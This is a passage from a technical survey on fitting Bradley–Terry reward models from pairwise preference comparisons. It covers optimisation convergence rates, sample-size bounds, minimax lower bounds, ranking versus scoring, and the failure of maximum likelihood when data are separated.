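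For 100 options, a reward range of 2 and equally many comparisons along each edge, the bounds for gradient descent are:

| Comparison graph | D/a | Steps for a millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 0.99 | 58 |
| One option against all others | 99 | 6,500 |
| Ring | 507 | 33,000 |
| Chain | 2,027 | 133,000 |

Vojnovic and colleagues' table lists the exact connectivity formulas for the ring and the chain under the wrong graphs, but its approximations are right. Choosing pairs at random works nearly as well as comparing every pair, provided each option appears in enough comparisons.

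The paper's bound for the MM algorithm is worse by a factor of 1+exp(R), where R is the reward range. For a range of 2, this factor is 8.4. The difference may be an artefact of the proof, since the two algorithms took almost equally long in the paper's simulations with small rewards.

The ratio D/a is also a poor guide to real running times. Vojnovic and colleagues ran the MM algorithm on three samples from a data set in which people chose the image that better expressed amusement, contempt or happiness. D/a is about 17 for happiness, 22 for amusement and 49 for contempt. The algorithm took 216 iterations for happiness, 145 for amusement and 130 for contempt, the reverse of the order expected from D/a.

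The acceleration that they propose is for the estimate with a gamma prior on each worth. The smaller the prior's rate β, the less curvature it adds in the otherwise flat direction. As in the two-feature example, slight curvature is worse for the algorithm than none. The bound on the number of iterations becomes proportional to 1+D/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks, although at β=0 exactly the problem disappears. Their remedy is to multiply all worths by a common factor after each iteration, so that their sum takes the value that the prior favours. The results for β=0.01 were:

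| Data | No prior | Prior | Prior, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement (sample) | 145 | 854 | 125 |
| NASCAR races | 11 | 695 | 11 |
| Chess (sample) | 121 | 122 | 117 |
| Chess (full) | no estimate | 2,217 | 2,291 |

The rescaling mostly undoes the slowdown that the prior caused. It didn't help on the full chess data because the comparison graph is disconnected. The level of each connected component then depends on the prior, and one common factor can adjust only the overall level. The choice of factor also matters, since the algorithm failed to converge for β=10 when Vojnovic and colleagues made the worths sum to 1 instead.

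Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) rearranges the equations behind Zermelo's update into a new iteration that computes the estimate without a prior faster, and reports speedups of over a hundred times in some cases. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, find that much of the gain comes from updating the options one after another, so that each update uses the newest values of the others. If the algorithm updates them all at once, it may not converge.

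Newman's update can fail to converge if all worths are updated at once, even with only two options. In Bradley's taste test, variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, so on these results alone its worth should be 4 times as large. With two options, the update sets each option's worth to its opponent's worth times its own ratio of wins to losses. Starting from equal worths, updating both at once gives 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16, and the next update makes them equal again. The ratio keeps alternating between 1 and 16. Updating one variant and then the other gives the correct ratio of 4 after one round. Han and colleagues prove that sequential updates always converge once they are close enough to the solution. They also prove that Newman's version is the fastest of its family, but only for graphs whose options form two groups, with comparisons only between the groups.

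None of these updates applies directly to a reward that is linear in general features, because every option's worth then depends on the same d weights and the upper bound no longer separates into one problem per parameter.

### Newton's method

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − [∇²ℓ(θ_t)]⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ_t).

Newton's method takes long steps in directions where the loss is nearly flat and short ones where it curves sharply, so differences in curvature between directions no longer slow convergence. Near the minimum, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. Newton's method started from zero needs three steps to achieve the same reduction that took gradient descent 3,900 steps on the same data.

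Newton's method can overshoot when it is far from the minimum. If a pair has a true gap of 1 and the current predicted gap is 4, the curvature is so small that the next prediction is about −10. Implementations therefore shorten any step that fails to lower the loss.

Each Newton step also requires solving a system of d linear equations. This is easy when training only a last layer with 2,048 features, because the Hessian has about 4 million entries, but it is impractical when billions of weights are trainable. Vojnovic and colleagues report that one common software package for Bradley–Terry models uses Fisher scoring, which is the same as Newton's method for this model, and that two others use MM.

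A compromise is to replace the inverse Hessian with 4Σ⁻¹, which one can compute once, before any labels arrive. This has the same effect as rescaling the features so that Σ becomes the identity matrix. The guaranteed number of steps is then 26 for a reward range of 2 and 189 for a range of 4, whatever Σ was originally.

### When further training gains nothing

Suppose the algorithm stops at a parameter θ̃ whose loss is ε above the minimum. Strong convexity in the Σ semi-norm gives

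(γ/2)(θ̃−θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ̃−θ̂) ≤ ε,

so stopping early adds at most √(2ε/γ) to the Σ-error. The rest of the error comes from label noise. Zhu and colleagues bound it, with probability at least 1−δ, by a constant times √((d+log(1/δ))/(γ²n)) when no flat direction interferes. No amount of training reduces this part.

When n is large, the training loss at θ* is on average about d/(2n) above the minimum, because θ̂ fits some of the noise. Once ε is far below d/(2n), the algorithm's estimate is closer to θ̂ than θ̂ is to θ*.

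With two features and 10,000 comparisons, d/(2n) is 0.0001. In the example with the rare informative pairs, the loss is still 0.0017 above its minimum after three steps, so it is too early to stop. After about 2,900 steps the gap is 0.000001. Each weight is then within about 0.04 of its value at the minimum, while label noise gives it a standard error of 0.31, so further steps are pointless. With ten times as many comparisons, only about 1,100 more steps would be worthwhile, because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of n.

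In practice ε is unknown, but the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality shows that it is at most |∇ℓ|²/(2μ), and the gradient is easy to compute. A small change in the parameters between iterations is weaker evidence that the algorithm is near the minimum. Vojnovic and colleagues stop when no parameter changes by more than 0.0001. In the example, gradient descent stopped by this rule would still leave each weight about 0.09 from its value at the minimum.

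Large reward models are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few comparisons at a time. Karimi and colleagues prove that with a constant step size, the expected gap shrinks linearly until it reaches a floor proportional to the step size. This floor is negligible if it is well below d/(2n). With suitably decreasing step sizes, the expected gap keeps shrinking and is proportional to 1/t after t steps.

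### Rates when a policy is trained as well

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses both optimisation and statistical errors for the whole of RLHF. They assume a linear reward and a log-linear policy, in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of its features. They train the reward model by gradient descent, returning to the bounded set after each step, and state that the squared Σ-distance to θ̂ shrinks like (1−1/n)^t.

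That rate would make the number of steps proportional to n. With 10,000 comparisons, a millionfold reduction would take about 138,000 steps. The 1/n comes from a lemma, a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality whose constant is proportional to 1/n. The lemma's proof fails because it bounds the gradient away from zero for every θ, although the gradient is zero at any minimum inside the set. Different comparisons' contributions to the gradient can cancel, as they do at θ=0 when two raters disagree about the same pair. Karimi and colleagues' argument still gives linear convergence when the minimum lies inside the set, at a rate that depends on γ and the eigenvalues of Σ.

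Nika and colleagues bound the policy's error after t steps by a term of order exp(−t)/β, where β is now the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The detailed version in their appendix has exp(−C(t−1)) instead, where C can be tiny. With two possible answers, β=1 and policy parameters of length at most 1, C is about 0.0000022, so reducing the bound by a factor of e takes about 450,000 steps. The theorem also requires at least as many policy features as prompt–answer combinations in the data.

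They also analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons with a logistic loss. In this loss, β² multiplies the curvature in every direction, so it cancels in the condition number. β therefore affects the condition number only through the predicted gaps, which affect γ. Their rate, (1/β)(1−β/n)^t, instead suggests that a small β slows training.

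## How many comparisons are needed for a given accuracy?

A large statistical literature, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews, shows that the maximum likelihood estimator θ̂ recovers the true parameters if the data follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them. That leaves open how many are enough. For linear rewards, the standard answer is a lemma by Zhu and colleagues. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1−δ,

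√((θ̂−θ*)ᵀ(Σ+λI)(θ̂−θ*)) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where B bounds the length of θ and C is a number that doesn't depend on the problem. The left side is never smaller than the Σ-error, so the lemma bounds the Σ-error too.

Ignoring λ, the error scales as √(d/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra comparisons, because going from 95% to 99.9% increases log(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 6.9.

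### The proof

Write Δ for the error θ̂−θ*. Since θ̂ minimises the loss over a set that contains θ*, the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*. Subtracting the same linear term from both sides of this inequality gives

ℓ(θ*+Δ) − ℓ(θ*) − ∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ.

The left side is the height of the loss above its tangent plane at θ*. By strong convexity it is at least (γ/2)ΔᵀΣΔ, so

(γ/2)ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ.

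The gradient at θ* consists only of label noise, so the inequality bounds the estimate's distance from θ* in terms of that noise and the curvature of the loss.

The next step separates the noise from the error. Let A = Σ+λI, which is invertible even if Σ is not. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors A^(−1/2)∇ℓ(θ*) and A^(1/2)Δ, gives

−∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ ≤ G·E, with G² = ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀA⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*) and E² = ΔᵀAΔ.

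E is the quantity that the lemma bounds, and G measures the size of the noise.

To bound G, let v_i = y_i − F(θ*·x_i) be the noise in label i. These terms are independent and have mean zero, and the gradient is −(1/n) Σ_i v_i x_i. If X is the matrix with the difference vectors as its rows, then

G² = vᵀMv, with M = (1/n²)XA⁻¹Xᵀ.

An expression of this kind is called a quadratic form, and its average size depends on the trace of M. If s_1, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of Σ, the trace is

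(1/n) Σ_j s_j/(s_j+λ) ≤ d/n.

The variance of a yes-or-no label is at most ¼, so each direction in feature space adds at most 1/(4n) to G² on average, even if few comparisons test that direction. Summed over all d directions, G² is at most d/(4n) on average. This bound depends on d but not on which pairs were compared.

A guarantee with probability 1−δ also needs a limit on how far G² can exceed its average. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, proved such a limit for noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. No eigenvalue of M exceeds 1/n, so their theorem gives

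G² ≤ τ²·(d + 2√(d·log(1/δ)) + 2log(1/δ))/n.

Zhu and colleagues take τ=1 because v_i always lies between −1 and 1. But τ=½ is enough, because the two values v_i can take are exactly 1 apart.

It remains to solve for E. Both θ̂ and θ* have length at most B, so ΔᵀΣΔ is at least E²−4λB², and the inequalities combine to

(γ/2)(E² − 4λB²) ≤ G·E.

This implies E² ≤ 4G²/γ² + 8λB². Inserting the bound on G² proves the lemma, and with τ=½ the constant C=3 is large enough.

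For the Σ-error alone, λ can go to zero. The gradient is a combination of the difference vectors, so it has no component in directions orthogonal to all of them, where the loss is flat. If every x is (1,1), the labels determine the sum of the two weights as fast as if there were only one feature. A positive λ is useful only for statements about the flat directions. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d+log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal and so increases the bound by only a factor of √2.

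### Why the lemma is not a budget

The lemma does not specify the value of the constant C. The required n grows with C², so guessing 30 when the true value is 3 means collecting a hundred times as many labels as necessary. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues provides a better way to estimate C than guessing.

The proof can also be tightened slightly. It used only the fact that the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*. But θ̂ is also the minimum of a convex function over a convex set, so the loss can't slope downwards from θ̂ towards θ*. Using this fact instead removes the factor ½ in front of γ and gives, for the Bradley–Terry model,

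Σ-error ≤ (1/(2γ))·√((d + 2√(d·log(1/δ)) + 2log(1/δ))/n).

Hsu and colleagues derive the same expression for ordinary least squares, with the standard deviation of the noise in place of 1/(2γ). The guarantee is therefore the same as if the rater had stated each reward gap as a number, with an error of standard deviation 1/(2γ). That standard deviation is 2 when all gaps are close to zero, 4.8 for a reward range of 2, and 28 for a range of 4.

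Once C is known, the remaining uncertainty is in γ. In the two-feature example with θ*=(2,−1), γ=0.070 if no difference vector is longer than (1,0.5). The explicit bound then requires about 66,000 comparisons for a Σ-error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. If the gaps are all about 1.5, the large-sample approximation gives about 4,000. Someone who knew only the bounds B=2.24 on the parameter and L=3.17 on the feature vectors would have to use a γ of about 0.0000007, and the explicit bound would then require more than 600 trillion comparisons.

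The lemma as printed has LB in the formula for γ instead of the correct 2LB, which would give only about 450 million comparisons in that last case. The corresponding theorem for rankings split into pairs is stated with 2LB.

Developers can therefore use the lemma to adjust a comparison budget when the number of features or the target accuracy changes, but not to set the initial budget.

### A sample size from the asymptotic formula

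A more realistic figure comes from the approximation for large n, in which the error is Gaussian with covariance 1/n times the inverse Fisher information. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix, which means that the feature differences are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. Suppose also that the gaps are close to zero. The Fisher information of a comparison is then ¼ times the identity on average, each weight has variance 4/n, and the expected squared error is

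4d/n.

With d=10 and n=4,000 this is 0.01, so the Euclidean error is about 0.1. The Σ-error is the same, because Σ is the identity. Each weight has a standard error of about 0.03. Solving for n gives n = 4d/ε² for a typical error of ε:

| Features | ε=0.2 | ε=0.1 | ε=0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 2,048 | 205,000 | 819,000 | 3.3 million |

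The last row has as many features as the frozen network in *OR Else*, but here a linear layer would be on top of them.

These figures are for a typical error. Keeping the error below 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 7,300 comparisons for ten features, instead of 4,000. The explicit bound with γ=¼ gives 10,800, about 1.5 times as many, which is close enough to be useful when the gaps are known to be small.

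Whether an error of 0.1 is small depends on the length of θ*, which equals the typical reward gap when Σ is the identity. If that gap is 0.5, the better option wins about 62% of the time, and an error of 0.1 is a fifth of the gap. The same error is a smaller fraction of a larger gap, but each comparison then carries less information, so 4d/n underestimates the error.

Zhu and colleagues checked the convergence on an artificial problem with four options. They varied n from 10 to 500, with 100 repetitions at each sample size, and the Σ-error converged towards zero as the theory predicts. An error proportional to √(1/n) would fall about sevenfold over that range. In simulations with Thurstone noise, Shah and colleagues found that the squared error fell in proportion to 1/n. The simulated raters in both studies followed the assumed model exactly, so the results check the mathematics but not whether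 the assumptions hold for real raters.

### Other link functions

The proof uses the Bradley–Terry model to obtain the curvature constant and to show that the noise terms v_i are bounded. Ge and colleagues extend the guarantee to other link functions. Their curvature condition, discussed earlier, works if it is required only for gaps that can occur, but the bound on the noise has a different problem.

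For a general link, the noise term that multiplies x_i in the gradient is

- F′/F if the first option wins,
- −F′/(1−F) if it loses,

with F and F′ evaluated at the true gap. The first case has probability F and the second 1−F, so the mean is zero. (The proof by Ge and colleagues omits the minus sign, without which the mean would be 2F′.) They then state that F′ is smaller than F "by definition", since F′ is a density and F is its distribution function, and conclude that the noise is never larger than 1.

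A density F′ can exceed its distribution function F. Under the Thurstone model, it does so at every gap below about −0.3. At a gap of −1, F′ is 0.242 and F is 0.159, a ratio of 1.5, and the ratio keeps growing as the gap becomes more negative. F′ can't be smaller than F in general, because the ratio depends on the units of reward. Measuring rewards in units ten times as large makes the density ten times as high and leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the standard logistic function, F′/F equals 1−F, which is below 1, so the original lemma is unaffected.

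The repair is to assume a bound. The two possible values of the noise term are F′/(F(1−F)) apart. If K is the largest value of this expression over the reward range, the rest of the proof goes through with τ=K/2, and the bound on the Σ-error becomes

(K/(2γ))·√((d + 2√(d·log(1/δ)) + 2log(1/δ))/n).

K is finite for any smooth link on a bounded range in which neither option is certain to win, so the theorem still holds. But its constant depends on the link through both K and γ, and neither appears in the final inequality as Ge and colleagues state it.

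Shah and colleagues had already dealt with this. Their bounds contain a second parameter,

ζ = (largest F′ on the reward range) / (F(R)(1−F(R))),

where R is the reward range. The numerator is the largest slope and the denominator is the smallest value of F(1−F), so ζ is at least K, and no noise term can exceed it. It is a cruder measure, though:

| Link | Reward range | γ | K | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
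| Bradley–Terry | 2 | 0.105 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 14 |
| Thurstone | 1 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Thurstone | 2 | 0.11 | 2.4 | 18 |

In the journal version, their upper bound on the expected squared Σ-error is a constant times (ζ²/γ²)·d/n. An earlier preprint has ζ/γ in place of ζ²/γ², but ζ/γ doesn't follow from the tail bound printed just above it. The journal version also gives γ=0.25 and ζ=1.43 as example values for the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between −1 and 1, but the definitions of γ and ζ instead give the values in the first row of the table.

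The same kind of bound exists for rewards that aren't linear. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) considers a finite list of N candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, one of which is the true one. The mean squared error in the predicted gaps is at most a constant times log(N/δ)/n. If the candidates are linear rewards whose d weights can each take k values, log N is d·log k, so the number of comparisons needed is again proportional to d. The paper gives the constant as 2e, about 5.4, but it should be (2e)², about 30, because the proof divides errors in probabilities by the slope of the logistic function to get errors in gaps, and those errors are squared.

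### Could another estimator need fewer comparisons?

Everything so far concerns maximum likelihood. Shah and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on d/n by more than a constant factor. They consider d options with a separate parameter each, and show that for every estimator there is a θ* in the bounded set for which the expected squared Σ-error is at least

c·d/(ζn)

for some constant c. The theorem requires n to be large enough that the labels say more about the rewards than the bound on them already did.

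The proof constructs a large set of parameter vectors that lie far apart but produce almost the same data. It starts with strings of d zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least 1% of positions. A result from coding theory guarantees roughly exp(0.3d) such strings. Shah and colleagues turn each string into a parameter vector by using its entries as coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ, each divided by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. The vectors are therefore most spread out in the directions where the data are least informative. Their pairwise Σ-distances lie between 0.1r and r, where r² = 0.01·d/(ζn).

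The other half of the argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of labels differs between two candidates. This divergence is the average amount by which the log-likelihood of the true candidate exceeds that of the other. For n comparisons it is at most nζ times the squared Σ-distance, and hence at most 0.01d, provided the link's slope never exceeds 1, as is the case for both standard links. Identifying one candidate among exp(0.3d) takes about 0.3d units of information, thirty times as much as the labels can provide, so by Fano's inequality any method will usually pick the wrong candidate. No estimator can therefore have a Σ-error reliably below half the smallest distance between candidates, because choosing the candidate nearest to its estimate would then reliably give the right one.

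Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument shows that their own lemma is optimal for general features. "Optimal" refers only to the dependence on d and n. With the constants from the proof, ten options, a reward range of 2 and one comparison of each of the 45 pairs, the theorem guarantees a typical Σ-error of at least 0.002, while the asymptotic formula gives about 0.9 for options of nearly equal quality. The upper and lower bounds also contain different powers of γ and ζ, which Shah and colleagues treat as fixed, so the bounds do not determine how the error depends on the reward range.

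Lee and Courtade prove lower bounds that improve uniformly on these bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. Their framework also covers comparisons with a numerical answer, such as an estimate of the gap between the two items.

### Would numerical scores need fewer answers?

If no estimator can get much more out of the comparisons, developers could ask raters for scores instead. Shah and colleagues show that scores are more efficient by at most a constant factor, even though a score can take many values and a comparison provides at most one bit. They assume Gaussian noise and n answers in total, with raters either scoring each of d options n/d times or comparing each pair equally often. The squared Euclidean error is proportional to d²/n either way. (Their proposition has d/n for both, which contradicts their earlier theorem but doesn't affect how the two methods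 compare.) Which method is better therefore depends on the noise and the reward range, not on the number of options or answers.

The constant is easy to work out when the options are close in quality. If a rater perceives the gap between two options with Gaussian noise and reports only its sign, the answer keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the perceived gap. If the rater perceives each option with the same noise when comparing as when scoring, about 1.57 comparisons give as much information as one score. A comparison gives more information than a score once the noise per option is about 20% lower than in scoring.

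To find out whether it is lower, Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. Each had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to give either scores or comparisons. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher:

| Task | Errors in comparisons | Errors in converted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
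|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising slogans | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

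The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers.

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and were faster in all seven. They had slightly more errors on slogans, the task closest to judging a chatbot's answers. If people compared two things by scoring each in their heads, the two error columns would be about equal.

For three of the tasks, the researchers also fitted the full models to the answers of five randomly chosen workers, and repeated this 100 times. For distances, the mean squared error per item was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores; for piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. Scores were slightly better for spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer had been almost equally noisy, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons. Comparisons gave the more accurate ranking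 in all three tasks. Comparing also took less time, so comparisons would have done even better relative to scores if the two groups had worked equal hours instead of having five workers each.

### How many comparisons is a ranking worth?

Raters can also rank several answers at once, as InstructGPT's labelers did with four to nine. InstructGPT's method splits each ranking into pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for this method that is the same as the bound for single pairs, except that n is now the number of rankings. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs but lowers the bound no more than one comparison would.

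This is too pessimistic, but counting 36 comparisons would be too generous. The Fisher information gives a figure in between. Suppose the answers are of nearly equal quality, their features are independent draws from one distribution, and raters follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which they repeatedly pick the best remaining answer with Bradley–Terry-like probabilities. The information in a ranking, measured in independent comparisons, is then:

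| Answers ranked | Pairs | Worth, fitted as a whole ranking | Worth, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

The last column is lower because splitting ignores the correlations between pairs from the same ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient for large n. In their simulations with three features, fitting the whole ranking had a smaller error than splitting, by a wider margin with nine answers than with four. Their finite-sample bound for fitting the whole ranking is worse by a factor of K² for rankings of K answers, which they attribute to a loose analysis. Under the table's assumptions, splitting needs only about 14% more rankings for the same accuracy with nine answers.

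Under these assumptions, ranking nine answers and splitting the result into pairs is a better use of an annotation budget than comparing pairs separately if the ranking takes the rater less time than about eleven separate comparisons.

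## What happens when one option almost always wins?

Most of the budgets above assume that the two options in a pair are about equally good. Raters often face easier choices. If one answer to an arithmetic question is right and the other is wrong, almost everyone picks the right one, so the labels reveal little about how much better it is.

Suppose each of ten features differs randomly by +1 or −1 between the two options in a pair. Raters care only about the first feature, with θ*=(4,0,…,0). Every reward gap is 4 or −4, so the better option wins 98.2% of the time. In 4,000 comparisons, the worse option wins about 72 times. Σ is close to the identity matrix, and the large-sample approximation gives a typical Σ-error of 0.38.

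The lemma by Zhu and colleagues gives a far larger figure, even if the allowed set contains only parameters that predict no gap above 4. The curvature constant γ is then 0.018, and √(d/(γ²n)) is 2.8 before multiplying by the unknown constant C. The explicit version of the bound guarantees an error of at most 2.3 with 95% probability, while the large-sample approximation gives 0.51. If the set allowed gaps of up to 10, the explicit bound would be about 900, although no two parameters in that set are more than 20 apart.

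The bound is loose because its proof combines the largest variance a label can have, ¼, with the smallest curvature, γ. The variance is ¼ only at a gap of zero, and the curvature is γ only at the largest gap. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, make this criticism of earlier work on a sequential problem with the same link function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's variance equals the curvature it adds, so lopsided pairs add little curvature but also little noise. If all gaps equal the reward range R, the error therefore grows like 1/√γ, or roughly exp(R/2), not 1/γ. In that case, the explicit bound overstates the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 1/(4γ), which is 14 for a range of 4 and 5,500 for a range of 10.

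### Using the curvature at the true parameter

A sharper analysis replaces the worst-case curvature with the curvature at θ*. Let H be the Hessian of the loss at θ*, and let the H-error be the square root of (θ̂−θ*)ᵀH(θ̂−θ*). Like the Σ-error, the H-error averages the squared errors in the predicted gaps, but it gives less weight to pairs in which one option almost always wins. The gradient at θ* has covariance H/n, so ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*) has mean exactly d/n, whatever the reward range.

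It remains to show that the curvature doesn't collapse somewhere between θ* and θ̂. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators Using Self-concordance*, use a property that Bach had introduced in 2010 to analyse logistic regression. A loss is pseudo self-concordant if its third derivative is never larger in absolute value than its second. For the logistic loss, the second derivative is c(t)=F(t)(1−F(t)) and the third is c(t)(1−2F(t)). The factor 1−2F(t) lies between −1 and 1, so the property holds. It follows that

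c(t+s) ≥ exp(−|s|)·c(t),

which means that the curvature shrinks by at most a factor of e for each unit by which the predicted gap changes. Between gaps of 4 and 5 it shrinks by a factor of 2.66, so the limit is nearly exact for lopsided pairs. The Thurstone loss doesn't have this property, because its curvature falls off faster and faster as the gap grows.

Now suppose that θ* and θ̂ disagree by at most S about the gap of any compared pair. Averaging the curvature along the line between them gives at least (1−exp(−S))/S times H. The rest of the proof is the same as before, with H in place of Σ, and for noise of typical size it gives

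H-error ≤ S/(1−exp(−S)) · √(d/n).

For S=1 the first factor is 1.58, and it approaches 1 as S shrinks. The bound contains no γ.

The argument assumes that θ̂ is close to θ*, which can be justified using convexity when the noise is small enough. In that case, the loss slopes upwards at every point on the boundary of a neighbourhood of θ*, and because the loss is convex, its minimum must lie inside. The neighbourhood has to be small enough that no predicted gap changes by more than about 1, which sets the minimum sample size. In the example with ten features and gaps of 4, this sample size is about 14,000 comparisons. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the figure of 0.38 for 4,000 comparisons may still be roughly right.

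Ostrovskii and Bach state the condition using ρ, the smallest number for which Σ ≤ ρH. When the model is correct, the required n is of order ρd², or the larger of ρd and d·log d under a slightly stronger assumption about the features. They also construct a replacement for the logistic loss that removes ρ from the condition. But the replacement isn't the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model, so its minimiser may not be θ* even with unlimited data.

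ρ can still grow exponentially with the reward range, but it is at most 1/γ. In the example, where every gap has the same size, ρ equals 1/γ, which is about 57. If all the gaps were 10, it would be about 22,000. Pairs with smaller gaps lower ρ. Ostrovskii and Bach show that when the difference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, ρ grows no faster than the cube of the typical gap. For a typical gap of 10, ρ is then about 800, whereas the old bound would be infinite because a Gaussian distribution has no largest gap.

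An error bound can also hold without a minimum sample size. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) applies self-concordance to linear rewards estimated from demonstrations of good behaviour instead of comparisons. One version of its theorem holds for any n but contains an extra factor that grows with the size of the parameter set. The same reasoning works for comparisons. Any gap differs by at most 2R between two allowed parameters, so S is at most 2R and the H-error is at most about 2R√(d/n), which grows only linearly with the range. The Σ-error can still be larger than the H-error by a factor of 1/√γ. If every gap is large, no estimator can remove that factor, because the labels don't contain the necessary information.

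All of this assumes that the pairs were chosen before any labels were seen. Faury and colleagues treat the case where each choice depends on earlier answers. In their bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks an action with features x and receives a reward of 1 with probability F(θ*·x), and otherwise 0. Its regret after T rounds is the expected reward it lost by not always picking the best action. They write κ for 1/γ, which is about 1,000 if the actions are advertisements and users click on the worst of them once in a thousand views. Earlier bounds on the regret were proportional to κ·d√T. They prove a bound of d√T + κd², up to logarithmic factors, using a new tail inequality that measures the accumulated noise relative to the Hessian at θ*.

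In this bound, κ no longer multiplies the term that dominates when T is large. But κd² remains the larger term until T reaches κ²d², which is 100 million rounds with ten features and κ=1,000.

### When no finite estimate exists

If labels are lopsided enough, the loss has no minimum. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, call data linearly separated if some non-zero θ never contradicts a label, meaning that s_i θ·x_i ≥ 0 for every comparison. Scaling up such a θ never raises the loss on any comparison. If the difference vectors span all directions, the loss is strictly convex and has a finite minimiser exactly when the data are not separated.

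If the gaps in the example are 10 instead of 4, the worse option wins on average once in 22,000 comparisons. With 4,000 comparisons, there is an 83% chance that it never wins, in which case θ* separates the data.

Data can also be separable because there are many features. If all options are equally good and the features have a continuous distribution, every label is a coin flip, but when n = 2d there is still a probability of ½ that some θ fits every label perfectly. A reward model with 2,048 features could fit 4,096 random labels perfectly half of the time. Chardon and colleagues cite results implying that real preferences can only make separation more likely.

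Bounding the length of θ guarantees a finite estimate, and so does a ridge penalty. But the bound or the penalty then determines how large the estimated gaps are. Suppose raters compare the same two options many times, with x=1, and always prefer the first. If θ has length at most B, the estimated gap is B. With a ridge penalty of weight λ, the estimates are:

| λ | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 |
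| 0.001 | 5.2 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 |

If a developer uses neither remedy, the point at which they stop training determines the scale. The labels give only a lower limit on the gap. If the first option wins all 1,000 comparisons, the gap is at least 5.8 with 95% confidence, but a gap of 50 is also consistent with the data.

Other estimators have the same problem as maximum likelihood. Shah and colleagues prove that if the rewards have no bound, the worst-case expected error of every estimator is infinite, in both Σ-error and Euclidean error. In their proof, the better option wins all n comparisons with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the reward vector. When that happens, the labels are the same for θ and 1,000θ, so the estimator must give the same answer for both and be far off for at least one. Replacing 1,000 with ever larger factors makes the expected error arbitrarily large. Any uniform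 guarantee must therefore assume a bound on the rewards. For a fixed θ*, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges as n grows.

### How many comparisons does a finite estimate take?

Chardon and colleagues answer this question up to constant factors for difference vectors with independent standard Gaussian entries. The length of θ* is then the typical reward gap. They call the larger of this length and e=2.72 the signal strength B. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and

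n ≥ c₁B(d+t),

then with probability at least 1−exp(−t) a finite estimate exists and its excess risk is at most c₂(d+t)/n. The excess risk is the amount by which the average loss on new pairs exceeds the loss of θ* on them. Conversely, if n is below c₃B(d+t), with d at least 70 and t at least 1, the probability that a finite estimate exists is at most 1−exp(−t). The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ don't depend on the problem.

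So the number of comparisons that is enough for an estimate to exist is also enough, up to a constant, to make it as accurate as large-sample theory predicts. The excess risk doesn't depend on B. Chardon and colleagues derive the best earlier general result for the Gaussian case from the work of Ostrovskii and Bach. It required n to be of order B⁸d, up to logarithmic factors, and had an extra factor of B³ in the risk.

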